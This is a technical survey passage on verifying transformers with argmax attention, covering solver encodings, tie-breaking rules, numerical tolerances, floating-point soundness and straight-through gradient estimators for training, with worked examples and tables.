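Products usually need more splitting than selection variables, because fixing a selection variable at 0 or 1 removes its relaxation error, while a product keeps some error until the range of one factor shrinks to a point. The solver stops when its bounds settle the question or the remaining error falls below a tolerance, and where it splits affects how soon that happens. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) proposes one procedure for choosing which neuron to split and another for optimising the split points in advance.

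An SMT solver can handle the products in *nonlinear real arithmetic*, the theory of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Tarski proved that this theory is decidable, so exact verification of a hard-attention network with bilinear scores is possible in principle. Isac and colleagues know of no decision procedure for networks with exponentials. The standard complete method for nonlinear real arithmetic, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables, so decidability does not mean that verification is practical for networks of useful size.

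### An exact encoding of a small trained transformer

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) encodes trained transformers as MIQCPs, but with sparsemax attention rather than argmax. The networks predict whether a car is about to leave its lane from ten time steps of driving data, each with 14 features. The verified network has one layer and two heads of dimension 4, with about 1,600 neurons in all. For each data point, Gurobi searches for the smallest change to the last time step that alters the predicted direction.

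Sparsemax needs a much more complex encoding than argmax. The encoding first sorts each query's scores with a matrix of 0–1 variables, then uses big-M constraints to find how many positions get a positive weight. A quadratic constraint encodes the division that sets the sparsemax threshold. The query–key and weight–value products are also quadratic. The whole problem has about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

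Two techniques speed up the search. One bounds each attention weight by combining the lowest possible score for its position with the highest possible scores elsewhere, and vice versa. The resulting intervals are usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1. The other searches outwards from the original input in shells of increasing distance, so the first problems have narrow variable ranges. Liao and colleagues tested both on five data points, with a time limit of about an hour:

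| Method | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 2,367 | 3,603 |
| Ordinary interval bounds | 1,704 | 3,605 |
| Interval bounds including sparsemax weights | 950 | 2,937 |
| Shells of width 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 |
| Sparsemax bounds and shells of width 0.01 | 223 | 644 |

The tenfold speed-up is an estimate from a very small sample, and the time limit cuts off the slowest runs. The best shell width also varied between data points. Even with the speed-up, verifying a tiny network with only one varying time step took minutes. Huang and colleagues also judge that exact SMT and MILP methods do not yet scale to a model the size of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

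The encoding made it possible to compare the robustness of a transformer with that of a similar-sized network without attention. The transformer was slightly more accurate (98.3% against 97.5%), but on 60 data points it was more robust on 26 and less robust on 32, with two ties. In a second test, with five networks of each type and 20 data points per network, the solver proved robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in all 100 cases without attention, but in only 69 of the 100 transformer cases.

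An argmax version of the same network should have a much smaller encoding. Ten tokens and two heads give 20 queries, and each query now needs 100 binary variables for sorting and ten for counting the positive weights, or 2,200 in total. Argmax would need 200 selection variables, and the products of weights and values would become linear. Since only one token varies, each head would have a single quadratic score. Liao and colleagues did not train or verify such a version, so its accuracy and solving time are unknown.

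### Exactness under solver tolerances

The constraints are exact, but numerical solvers satisfy them only approximately. In the example with $x + y = 1$, position 2 can tie if position 3 has a score of 0.25, but always loses if that score is 0.2500005. A solver that accepts errors of $10^{-6}$ cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. The user can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. A reported proof is harder to check because it depends on the solver having made no mistakes when it discarded parts of the search.

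Strict inequalities are also a problem because these solvers only accept constraints that allow equality. Sparsemax gives a position a positive weight if a quantity $\rho$ is above 0. Liao and colleagues require $\rho$ to be either at most 0 or at least a small constant (they suggest $10^{-6}$). This excludes inputs with $\rho$ between these values, so a counterexample among them could go unreported. If time runs out, their procedure returns either a valid counterexample that may not be the closest, along with the solver's remaining optimality gap, or a distance within which the solver has found that no counterexample exists. An SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic avoids these tolerances but is usually slower.

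### Layer normalisation

Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's coordinates and divides by a measure of their spread $\sigma$, before applying a learned gain and offset. Leaving out the gain and offset, a MIQCP can represent this exactly as

$$\sigma y_i = x_i - \mu, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon, \qquad \sigma > 0,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This adds a product for every coordinate, and the bounds on $y_i$ become very loose if $\sigma$ can be small. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their networks with a linear variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide. Their proofs cover the trained network because it uses that variant itself.

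The change did not reduce accuracy much in their application. One-layer sparsemax transformers predicted the direction correctly in 98.0% of cases with standard normalisation and in 98.3% with either the linear variant or no normalisation. These results come from a single task and networks of at most two layers, so deeper networks may still need the division.

Dividing a query by a positive number rescales all its scores equally and leaves the argmax unchanged, so the encoder can ignore the query's $\sigma$ if the query has no offset. But each key is divided by its own $\sigma$, which can change the ranking.

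### Is softmax the bottleneck?

The case for argmax is weaker if verifiers can handle softmax well enough. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the softmax problem exactly. It assumes that the values are fixed and that each score varies independently within its own interval. The largest output then occurs with every score at one end of its interval. After sorting the $n$ positions by value, the solver only has to try each $m$ from 0 to $n$, with the scores of the top $m$ positions at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends. This takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

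In one example, the scores are 1, 3 and 2, the values are 10, 20 and 40, and each score can vary by 0.4 in either direction. The four candidates give softmax outputs of 24.0, 27.7, 24.7 and 24.0, so the exact maximum is about 27.7. Argmax always outputs 20, because the second score stays the largest. If the scores can vary by 0.6, the softmax maximum rises to only 29.8, but argmax can switch to 40. An argmax head is therefore simpler to encode but not necessarily more robust.

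Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added a better method of handling softmax to CROWN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds. On networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones using 16 image patches, this raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel from 20.3% to 77.8%. On a network with a full transformer block that classifies ten types of clothing, the share of all test images proved robust to changes of up to 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. None of the tested networks had layer normalisation or more than one block.

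These proofs are incomplete because only the softmax step is exact. Separate score intervals do not capture the scores' dependence on the same input, as with the interval test in the three-position example. They also do not capture connections between scores and values, such as a token whose value falls whenever its score rises. On very small test problems with a single query, solving softmax exactly reduced the average error in the bound by 0.048, leaving an error of 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the bounds on the values.

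Ataei goes further and argues that the bilinear score is what makes attention hard to verify. With a fixed query, he computes the worst case of a softmax head to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, even when scores and values depend on the same tokens. The method asks whether the output can exceed some number $\lambda$. With scores $s_j$ and values $h_j$, this is the same as asking whether

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0$$

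is possible. Each term depends on a different token, so the algorithm can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest feasible $\lambda$. If the query varies too, this separation fails. Ataei proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, even for two tokens whose mutual score varies by no more than 2.

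Experiments also suggest that the products are a source of error. Huang and colleagues improved only the bounds on products and reported proofs for 85% of the instances that existing methods could not verify. Their networks and baseline verifiers differ from those used to measure the gains from exact softmax bounds, so the two results don't show whether products or softmax is the larger obstacle in general.

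These results weaken the claim that softmax alone makes attention intractable to verify, especially for a single head or when a numerical bound is enough. However, they do not exactly encode a whole softmax network. A complete verifier has to track how each attention output varies with the input, because later layers combine it with other quantities that depend on the same input. A MILP can represent that relationship exactly through any number of layers if attention uses argmax and the scores are linear, whereas softmax leaves exponentials in the encoding even if every query is fixed. The advantage of argmax is therefore clearest in networks whose queries or keys are fixed, depend only on position, or are one-hot. When both vary continuously, the solver has to branch on the query–key products as well as on the selection variables.

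## Ties between scores and how the encoding must treat them

The output of an argmax head jumps where two scores are equal. In the three-position example with scores $x$, $1-x$ and 0.2 and values 0, 2 and 5, the head outputs 2 for every $x$ below 0.5 and 0 for every $x$ above it. At $x = 0.5$ the first two positions tie, and the output depends on the tie rule:

| Tie rule | Output at $x = 0.5$ | Output at most 1 for every $x \ge 0.5$? |
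|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 0 | Yes |
| Rightmost | 2 | No |
| Average | 1 | Yes |

A property can therefore hold under one rule and fail under another, so a verifier has to encode the rule the deployed code follows.

With continuous inputs, random tests almost never hit a tie, but solvers often do. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and the constraint $s_j \ge s_k$ bounds that region with a face where the two scores are equal, so the search for an extreme output often ends at a tie. With discrete inputs, ties are common even in ordinary data. If the model has no position information, for example, two copies of a word have the same key and therefore the same score. A tie is harmless if the tied positions also have equal values.

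### The exact leftmost rule

In terms of the selection variables, the leftmost rule is

$$z_j = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; s_j > s_k \ \text{ for all } k < j \quad\text{and}\quad s_j \ge s_k \ \text{ for all } k > j.$$

Exactly one position meets these conditions, whatever the scores are. The rightmost rule swaps the strict and non-strict comparisons. In the example, the leftmost rule selects position 2 if $1 - x > x$, which means $x < 0.5$, and position 1 otherwise.

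*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) also covers queries that have nothing to attend to. The first token has this problem if the mask hides both the token itself and everything after it, and the head then outputs a zero vector. If the encoding still required this query's selection variables to add up to 1, it would contain the constraint $0 = 1$. The whole program would then be infeasible, so the solver would appear to prove every property.

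SMT solvers accept strict inequalities, so the encoding can state the tie-breaking rule directly. The nested if-then-else expression for three positions implements this rule because it selects position 2 only if the test for position 1 fails. The version with Boolean selection variables needs strict comparisons with earlier positions; otherwise, it allows any of the tied positions to be selected.

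MILP solvers cannot use the strict comparisons directly. Gurobi explains on its support site that a strict inequality defines a set without its boundary, so an optimisation problem may have no solution. For example, there is no largest number below 0.5. Within the solver's tolerances, $x < a$ and $x \le a$ are also the same constraint. A MILP encoding therefore has to allow any maximiser, require a margin, or use scores that differ by at least a fixed amount whenever they are not equal.

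### Allowing any maximiser

The simplest choice is to keep $s_j \ge s_k$ for every pair, as the base encoding does. Every output of the leftmost or rightmost model is still a possible solution, so a proof is valid for both. However, the solver can return false counterexamples. For the property "output at most 1 for every $x \ge 0.5$", it can set $x = 0.5$, select position 2 and report an output of 2. The leftmost model outputs 0 there, and the property is true of that model.

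Running the model on the reported input exposes the error but does not show whether the property holds. The user cannot exclude $x = 0.5$ and search again, because the remaining inputs satisfy $x > 0.5$, another strict inequality. The property can also be false even when the reported input fails the check. If the region is $x \ge 0.4999$, the solver may again return $x = 0.5$, although the model outputs 2 at $x = 0.4999$.

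A second optimisation can tell these cases apart. It replaces each strict comparison $s_j > s_k$ with $s_j \ge s_k + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a shared variable capped at 1 to keep it bounded. It still requires the output to violate the property, and it maximises $\delta$. For $x \ge 0.5$, a violation requires position 2, so $\delta$ is at most $1 - 2x$, which is never above 0. Violations therefore occur only at ties that the leftmost rule resolves the other way, so the property holds. For $x \ge 0.4999$, the maximum is 0.0002, reached at a real counterexample. A strict negated property, such as "output above 1", needs the same $\delta$.

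This method is exact in real arithmetic for any number of heads, as long as the rest of the encoding is linear. Solver tolerances still make very small maxima imprecise.

### Demanding a margin

The usual substitute for a strict inequality is a fixed margin $\varepsilon$, as in the sparsemax encoding of Liao and colleagues. For every earlier position $k < j$, the encoder writes

$$s_j \ge s_k + \varepsilon - (u_k - l_j + \varepsilon)(1 - z_j).$$

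With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, selecting position 2 requires $1 - x \ge x + 0.001$, or $x \le 0.4995$. Selecting position 1 still requires $x \ge 0.5$. Inputs with $0.4995 < x < 0.5$ satisfy neither condition, so the encoding excludes them.

The solver now correctly proves that the output is at most 1 for $x \ge 0.5$. But it also proves the same claim for $x \ge 0.4999$, which is false because the output at $x = 0.4999$ is 2.

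The same difficulty arises with decision trees, which send an input to the right if a feature is strictly above a threshold. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations* sets the margin $\varepsilon$ to 0 by default, so the solver may take either branch when the feature equals the threshold. This can also happen if $\varepsilon$ is positive but below the solver's feasibility tolerance.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ shrinks the gap, but if it is too small, the solver's numerical errors can cancel its effect. In the example, the big-M constant for positions 1 and 2 is about 1. If the solver accepts $z_2 = 0.99999$, the constraint loosens by about $10^{-5}$. The default feasibility tolerance given in Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* adds another $10^{-6}$, so a margin below about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ may fail to exclude the tie. If the constant were 1,000, the slack would be about 0.01, and even $\varepsilon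 = 0.001$ would be unreliable. If the constants cannot be tightened, Gurobi suggests stating the implication directly as an indicator constraint, which may be more accurate but often takes longer to solve.

The two encodings can also be used together. A proof that allows any maximiser is valid, and a counterexample found with a margin follows the real tie rule, barring solver error. If only the encoding that allows any maximiser yields a violation, the property is neither proved nor refuted. Any real counterexample must then contain a query whose selected position scores less than $\varepsilon$ above an earlier one.

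### Scores on a known grid

Suppose every possible score is a multiple of some number $g$. Then $s_j > s_k$ means exactly the same as $s_j \ge s_k + g$, so a margin of $g$ excludes no allowed input. In the example, let $x$ be a multiple of 0.0001, which a MILP can enforce with an integer variable. All three scores are then multiples of 0.0001, and a margin of that size gives the right answer to both questions:

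| Encoding | Output at most 1 for $x \ge 0.5$ (true) | Output at most 1 for $x \ge 0.4999$ (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Any maximiser | False counterexample at $x = 0.5$ | Violation found, but possibly at $x = 0.5$ |
| Margin 0.001 | Proved | Wrongly proved |
| Margin 0.0001, $x$ on the grid | Proved | Real counterexample at $x = 0.4999$ |

Integer weights and one-hot inputs put the scores on an evenly spaced grid. If the inputs are discrete but the weights are arbitrary, the scores are unevenly spaced, but there are only finitely many. The encoding can then use the smallest positive difference between two scores that the same query can produce as its margin. Half of that difference works better in practice because it leaves equal room for solver error on both sides.

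When scores lie on a grid with spacing $g$, the encoder can also remove ties by subtracting $gj/n$ from the score of position $j$, where $n$ is the number of positions. The corrections for any two positions differ by less than $g$, so they never reverse a real difference between scores. Positions that were tied now differ by at least $g/n$, and the leftmost has the highest score. The base encoding is then exact without any strict inequality. A penalty that grows with distance from the query would similarly reproduce the closest-match rule of Transformer Programs, as long as another rule separates matches at the same distance.

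### Heads that depend on ties

Some heads rely on ties by design. For example, a head that gives every earlier position the same score attends to the previous token under the rightmost rule and to the first token of the sequence under the leftmost rule. If the encoding allows any maximiser, the solver can choose any earlier token for every query, so false counterexamples are no longer limited to rare inputs.

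The choice of tie-breaking rule affects what a model can compute. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves that leftmost-hard attention is strictly less expressive than rightmost-hard attention in transformers with fixed precision, no position encodings, and a mask that restricts each position to earlier ones. The paper does not train or verify any models.

One half of the proof shows that rightmost attention can imitate leftmost attention in two steps. Suppose a query should find the earliest position before it that has some feature. One attention operation marks every position that comes after one with the feature. A second operation then looks for a position that has the feature but no mark. Only the first position with the feature qualifies, so the tie rule no longer matters.

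The other half uses the previous-token head. For leftmost attention to read the previous token, that token would have to be the only earlier position with the highest score for every query at once. Jerad and colleagues showed that this is impossible without position encodings.

Yang and colleagues proved in their paper on masked transformers that, with rightmost attention, these models recognise exactly the star-free languages. A star-free language can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without a repetition operator. The language of correctly matched brackets of limited depth is an example. Models with leftmost attention cannot recognise that language, although they can test whether certain symbols occur in a given order with others in between. If the mask instead restricts each position to later ones, the results for leftmost and rightmost attention swap.

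Jerad and colleagues combined their theorem with a result by Li and Cotterell to show that, at fixed precision, softmax attention and average-hard attention are exactly as expressive as leftmost-hard attention. They suggest that this may help explain why ordinary transformers struggle with a task in which each "read" instruction must return the symbol from the most recent "write". A rightmost rule can easily find the most recent write, but a leftmost rule in general cannot. An encoding that uses the wrong tie-breaking rule can therefore describe a model that no weights could reproduce under the deployed rule.

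### Encoding average-hard attention

Average-hard attention needs a different encoding because it can output a value that no single position holds. In the example, the tied values are 0 and 2, and it outputs their average, 1. An encoding that selects one maximiser excludes this output, so it would yield a false proof that the average-hard model never outputs anything between 0.5 and 1.5.

The encoder can give each position a 0–1 variable $t_j$ for membership of the tied set, and write $m$ for the highest score:

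$$m \ge s_j, \qquad t_j = 1 \Rightarrow s_j = m, \qquad t_j = 0 \Rightarrow s_j < m, \qquad \sum_j t_j \ge 1.$$

The output $o$ is the sum of the tied values divided by the size of the set. To avoid dividing by an unknown, the encoder adds another 0–1 variable $y_c$ for each possible size $c$ from 1 to $n$:

$$\sum_c y_c = 1, \qquad \sum_c c\,y_c = \sum_j t_j, \qquad y_c = 1 \Rightarrow c\,o = \sum_j t_j v_j.$$

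Each $c$ is a known number, and the products $t_j v_j$ have the same exact linear form as in unique-hard attention. With 16 positions, each query has 32 binary variables instead of 16, and 65,535 possible tied sets instead of 16 possible selections. The network with 128 queries would need 4,096 binary variables instead of 2,048.

The condition for $t_j = 0$ is strict, so the earlier difficulty applies here too. Weakening it to $s_j \le m$ lets the solver leave tied positions out of the set. At $x = 0.5$ the solver can then produce 0, 1 or 2, although only 1 is correct. Proofs are still valid under the weaker condition, but counterexamples may be false.

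The extra variables may be worth adding for models that need to count. If an average-hard head gives all positions the same score and each value is 0 or 1, its output is the fraction of ones, which a unique-hard head cannot compute in one step. Strobl, Angluin and colleagues proved in *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) that average-hard transformers can compute some string transformations that unique-hard transformers cannot. The equivalence with leftmost attention holds only at fixed precision, so this result does not contradict it.

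### When there is no closest counterexample

Many robustness studies look for the smallest input change that alters the output, but with hard attention this smallest change may not exist. For example, the leftmost model outputs 0 at $x = 0.7$ and 2 at any $x$ below 0.5, so any decrease of more than 0.2 changes the output. A decrease of exactly 0.2 gives $x = 0.5$, where the output is still 0. The distances that change the output therefore have an infimum of 0.2 but no minimum.

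From the other side, the smallest change does exist. At $x = 0.3$ the output is 2, and increasing $x$ by exactly 0.2 reaches $x = 0.5$, where the output becomes 0. The rightmost rule reverses the two cases.

A network made of continuous operations avoids this problem if the counterexample condition is non-strict. The inputs for which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one then form a set that includes its boundary, so within a bounded region one of them is closest. In the hard-attention example, the inputs with an output of at least 1 are those with $x < 0.5$, which excludes the boundary point $x = 0.5$.

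A MILP that allows any maximiser would report a smallest distance of 0.2 from $x = 0.7$ and return $x = 0.5$ as the adversarial input. The distance is correct as a limit, but the model's output at $x = 0.5$ is the same as at $x = 0.7$. An accurate report would state that no change of up to 0.2 alters the output, and that for any larger distance, some change within it does. It would demonstrate the second claim with an input slightly beyond the boundary, such as $x = 0.4999$.

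### Floating-point scores

So far the scores have been real numbers, but deployed code rounds them, which can create a tie, break one or reverse a close ranking. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. If this were one position's score and another position scored 0.5, argmax would select different positions in the two formats. The order of operations also matters. In double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ is 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ is 1.

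Hard attention magnifies rounding errors in scores. In a continuous network, a small enough error in a score changes the output only slightly, but at a near-tie, the same error can change an argmax output from 0 to 2.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number model without being sound for the deployed one. They also misled every verifier they tested by building classifiers that detect the precision or order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier does not help, because the verifier still analyses the real-number model. Accidental errors can also invalidate a guarantee. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a pretrained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. Neither demonstration targeted argmax attention.

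One remedy is to allow every selection that rounding could cause. If the computed scores differ from the real ones by at most $\eta$, the encoder replaces the exact rule by

$$z_j = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; s_j \ge s_k - 2\eta \quad \text{for all } k \ne j.$$

For the example with $\eta = 0.0001$, this allows position 2 up to $x = 0.5001$. The solver can no longer prove that the output is at most 1 for $x \ge 0.5$, but it can for $x \ge 0.501$, and this proof covers the rounded scores. The encoding also needs a valid $\eta$. For a single-precision dot product of 64 terms whose absolute values add up to at most 100, a standard bound gives about 0.0004 for any order of summation, if the query and key are exact. The query and key are inexact in deeper layers, so the bounds grow. The other operations in the network also need their own error bounds.

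Fixed-point arithmetic may suit hard attention better. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to sound verification of deployed networks, because its rounding error is bounded. If the deployed head computes its scores as integers without overflow, the order of summation does not change them. The scores also lie on a known grid, so the exact tie constraints apply to the numbers the hardware compares.

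### Solver errors and replay

Numerical errors in the solver can cause false proofs as well as false counterexamples, because a verifier normally takes infeasibility to mean that no counterexample exists. Gurobi rescaled the variables of a test problem by factors of up to $10^8$, which does not change whether a solution exists. The solver had found the optimum of the original problem, but it stopped almost at once on the rescaled one and reported it as "infeasible or unbounded". Stricter tolerances do not fully prevent such errors. Gurobi suggests lowering the feasibility tolerance to $10^{-9}$ to diagnose borderline cases, but *GUROBI General Feasibility*, a documentation page from AIMMS, whose modelling software uses the solver, warns that too low a value can itself lead to a false report of infeasibility.

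Replay, or running the deployed code on each reported counterexample, catches only the errors that produce a counterexample. Lee and colleagues, for instance, treat an input from Z3 as a candidate until the Python program extracted from the model gives a wrong output on it. An annual competition for neural network verifiers has had to set precise rules for this step. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers published a second set of results with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

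Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that relaxing the constraints by a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample did not count against tools that had claimed a proof.

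An output tolerance of that kind would not help with a hard-attention tie. If rounding selects the other position in the example, the output is wrong by 2. The useful quantity to record during replay is the score margin at every query. If every margin is well above the possible rounding error, the selections should be the same on other hardware. Otherwise, they could vary even between runs on the same machine, because deployed software may add numbers in a different order each time (*TAO*, 2025). Maximising $\delta$ also helps, if the shared margin applies to later positions as well as earlier ones. For the false claim that the output is at most 1 for every $x \ge 0.4$, the solver could return the counterexample $x = 0.4999$, where position 2 wins by 0.0002. Maximising $\delta$ gives $x = 0.4$, where it wins by 0.2.

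## Training with a hard forward pass and a substitute gradient

A neural network learns by gradient descent. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure fails for an argmax head because small changes in its scores almost never change its output.

### Where the gradient stops

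If a query has scores 2, 1 and 0 at three positions whose values are 0, 2 and 5, the head selects position 1 and outputs 0. The output stays 0 if the first score falls to 1.5 or the second rises to 1.5, so its derivative with respect to every score is zero. At a tie for the highest score, the output jumps and has no derivative.

Backpropagation passes $g$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the head's output, to the value at position 1, because the head copied it. It passes zero to the other two values and to all three scores. Every term in the query and key gradients contains a score gradient, so these gradients are zero too. The value matrix $V$ and the layers around the head still learn, but $Q$ and $K$ stay at their random initial settings. The head's selections then change only as a side effect of changes in the vectors that $Q$ and $K$ multiply.

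*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which makes a simulated games console differentiable, compares such switches to max-pooling, where the gradient reaches the winning number but not its location. Max-pooling outputs the winning number, so training can still adjust it. A hard-attention head discards its winning score, so none of its scores receive a gradient.

### One-hot weights forward, softmax backward

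The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth function in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version passes the gradient through an on–off neuron as if the neuron had returned its input unchanged.

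For attention, let $y$ be the one-hot vector of the argmax and $p$ the softmax of the same scores. The head uses the weights

$$\alpha = p + \text{sg}(y - p),$$

where sg, the stop-gradient operator, returns its argument in the forward pass and has derivative zero in the backward pass. The forward value is therefore $y$, but the derivative is that of $p$. Since the output is $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, the gradient on weight $j$ is $g \cdot v_j$. The derivative of $p_j$ with respect to score $i$ is $p_j(1 - p_j)$ if $i = j$ and $-p_j p_i$ otherwise. Multiplying and summing gives

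$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx p_i\Big(g \cdot v_i - \sum_j p_j\, g \cdot v_j\Big).$$

With $g = 1$, the example gives:

| Position | Score | Value | Softmax weight | True gradient | Straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.665 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.366 |

Here $g = 1$ means a larger output would raise the loss. Gradient descent therefore raises the first score, which belongs to the smallest value, and lowers the other two. The scores at positions 2 and 3 get gradients even though the values there did not affect the output. *Efficient VQ-QAT and Mixed Vector/Linear quantized Neural Networks* (2026) relies on the same property to compress networks. It replaces each group of weights with one entry from a learned codebook, chosen by one-hot attention, and the unchosen entries' probabilities still get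 gradients. The drawback is that training has to compute $g \cdot v_j$ for every position, whereas inference reads only one value.

### Why the estimate is biased

The formula treats the loss as a straight line with the slope it has at the current output. Suppose the target output is 2 and the loss is half the squared error. At the current output of 0, the loss is 2 and $g = -2$. By this approximation, selecting position 2 would lower the loss by 4 and selecting position 3 would lower it by 10. In fact, position 2 would lower it by 2, and position 3 would raise it by 2.5, because its value, 5, is further from the target than 0 is.

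Multiplying the last column of the table by −2 gives score gradients of 1.250, −0.519 and −0.731, so training raises the third score faster than the second. If the steps are small, the second score still overtakes the first before the third does, because it started closer. The output is then 2, $g$ becomes 0 and learning stops at the right answer. If the second and third scores had both started at 1, the third would have overtaken the first before the second did.

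The true gradient of an argmax head is zero, so it gives no useful standard for measuring bias. A better one comes from selecting the position at random with probabilities $p$. The expected loss is then $\sum_j p_j L_j$, where $L_j$ is the loss if the head selects position $j$, and this is a smooth function of the scores. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) proves that the straight-through gradient, averaged over the random choice, equals the exact gradient with every difference $L_i - L_j$ replaced by its straight-line approximation. It is therefore unbiased if the loss is linear in the output, and usually biased otherwise. For the example:

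| Position | Loss if selected | Exact gradient of the expected loss | Average straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.176 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.425 | −0.275 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.249 | −0.388 |

The estimate for position 3 has the wrong sign, so training would raise the score of the worst choice. Bengio and colleagues claimed that the sign is correct only for a single layer of on–off neurons and gave no such guarantee for deeper networks. With three positions to choose from, the sign can be wrong even with one attention head.

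### The unbiased alternative

REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator, needs no slope at all. It samples a position $j$, observes the loss, and uses

$$(L_j - b)\,(\mathbb{1}[i = j] - p_i)$$

as the gradient on score $i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 for the sampled position and 0 for the others, and $b$ is a baseline that does not depend on the sample. Choices that lead to a loss above the baseline become less likely, and the average over samples is the exact gradient.

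The estimate is noisy. For position 3 in the example, its average is the correct 0.249, but with $b = 0$ a single sample has a standard deviation of 1.21. Reducing the standard error to half the average would take about 95 samples. Setting $b$ to the expected loss lowers the standard deviation to 0.72. The straight-through estimate has a lower standard deviation, 0.56, but its average has the wrong sign. The noise is worse in a transformer because each query's estimate contains the loss of the whole network, which also depends on every other query's random choice.

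The trade-off was known before transformers existed. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) derived an unbiased but noisy estimator for on–off neurons. *MuProp* (2015) described the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance, and reported that its own unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks. In image recognition, where "hard attention" usually means looking at a few patches of an image, REINFORCE was a standard training method. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) used it in *Saccader* to train a convolutional network, with a reward of 1 if the prediction after six glimpses was right and 0 otherwise. To reduce noise, they used the average accuracy of each batch as the baseline and sampled two sequences of glimpses. They also had to pretrain the part that chooses locations, because a randomly initialised one received too few rewards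 to learn from. Their model takes the argmax at test time, but it is not a transformer and they did not verify it.

### The temperature of the backward pass

The softmax in the backward pass need not have the temperature 1. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) writes the straight-through estimator with a temperature $\tau$ that affects only the gradient. The forward pass stays the same, so changing $\tau$ changes what the model learns but not what it computes. These are the gradients for the example with $g = 1$, including the factor $1/\tau$ from the chain rule:

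| Backward temperature | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | −0.544 | 0.396 | 0.149 |
| 1 | −0.625 | 0.260 | 0.366 |
| 5 | −0.161 | −0.0003 | 0.161 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the estimate is nearly useless for training because it is close to the argmax's true gradient, which is zero almost everywhere. The small remaining signal goes to the two highest-scoring positions. At a temperature of 5, all positions have almost equal weight, whatever their scores. Position 2 then gets almost no signal because its value is close to the average of the three values.

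At a low temperature, a few near-ties contribute a great deal to the gradient, while most training examples contribute almost nothing. With two positions whose values differ by 1, the gradient at an exact tie is $g/(4\tau)$, or 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1 and $g = 1$. At a score margin of 1, it falls to about 0.0005. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off for sampled choices, where a low temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance.

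Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026), in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, interpret this split physically, with the forward pass at temperature zero and the backward pass at a positive temperature. Their heads compare each score with a fixed threshold instead of taking an argmax, so a query may attend to any number of positions or none. They point out that no softmax temperature produces such a pattern. They trained small image classifiers with a backward temperature of about 0.14 for attention. At that temperature, the gradient for a score exactly on the threshold is about 400 times as large as for a score 1 above or below it.

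### Hard retrieval attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers*, applied straight-through training to machine translation. For each query in a hard head, a training step does the following:

1. Compute the scores and their softmax $p$, as in ordinary attention.
2. Draw one position at random with probabilities $p$, and output its value.
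3. In the backward pass, compute $g \cdot v_j$ for every position $j$ and treat the results as the gradient on $p$.
4. Pass that gradient through the ordinary softmax derivative to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys.
5. Give each value the sum of the gradients from the queries that selected it, or zero if no query did.

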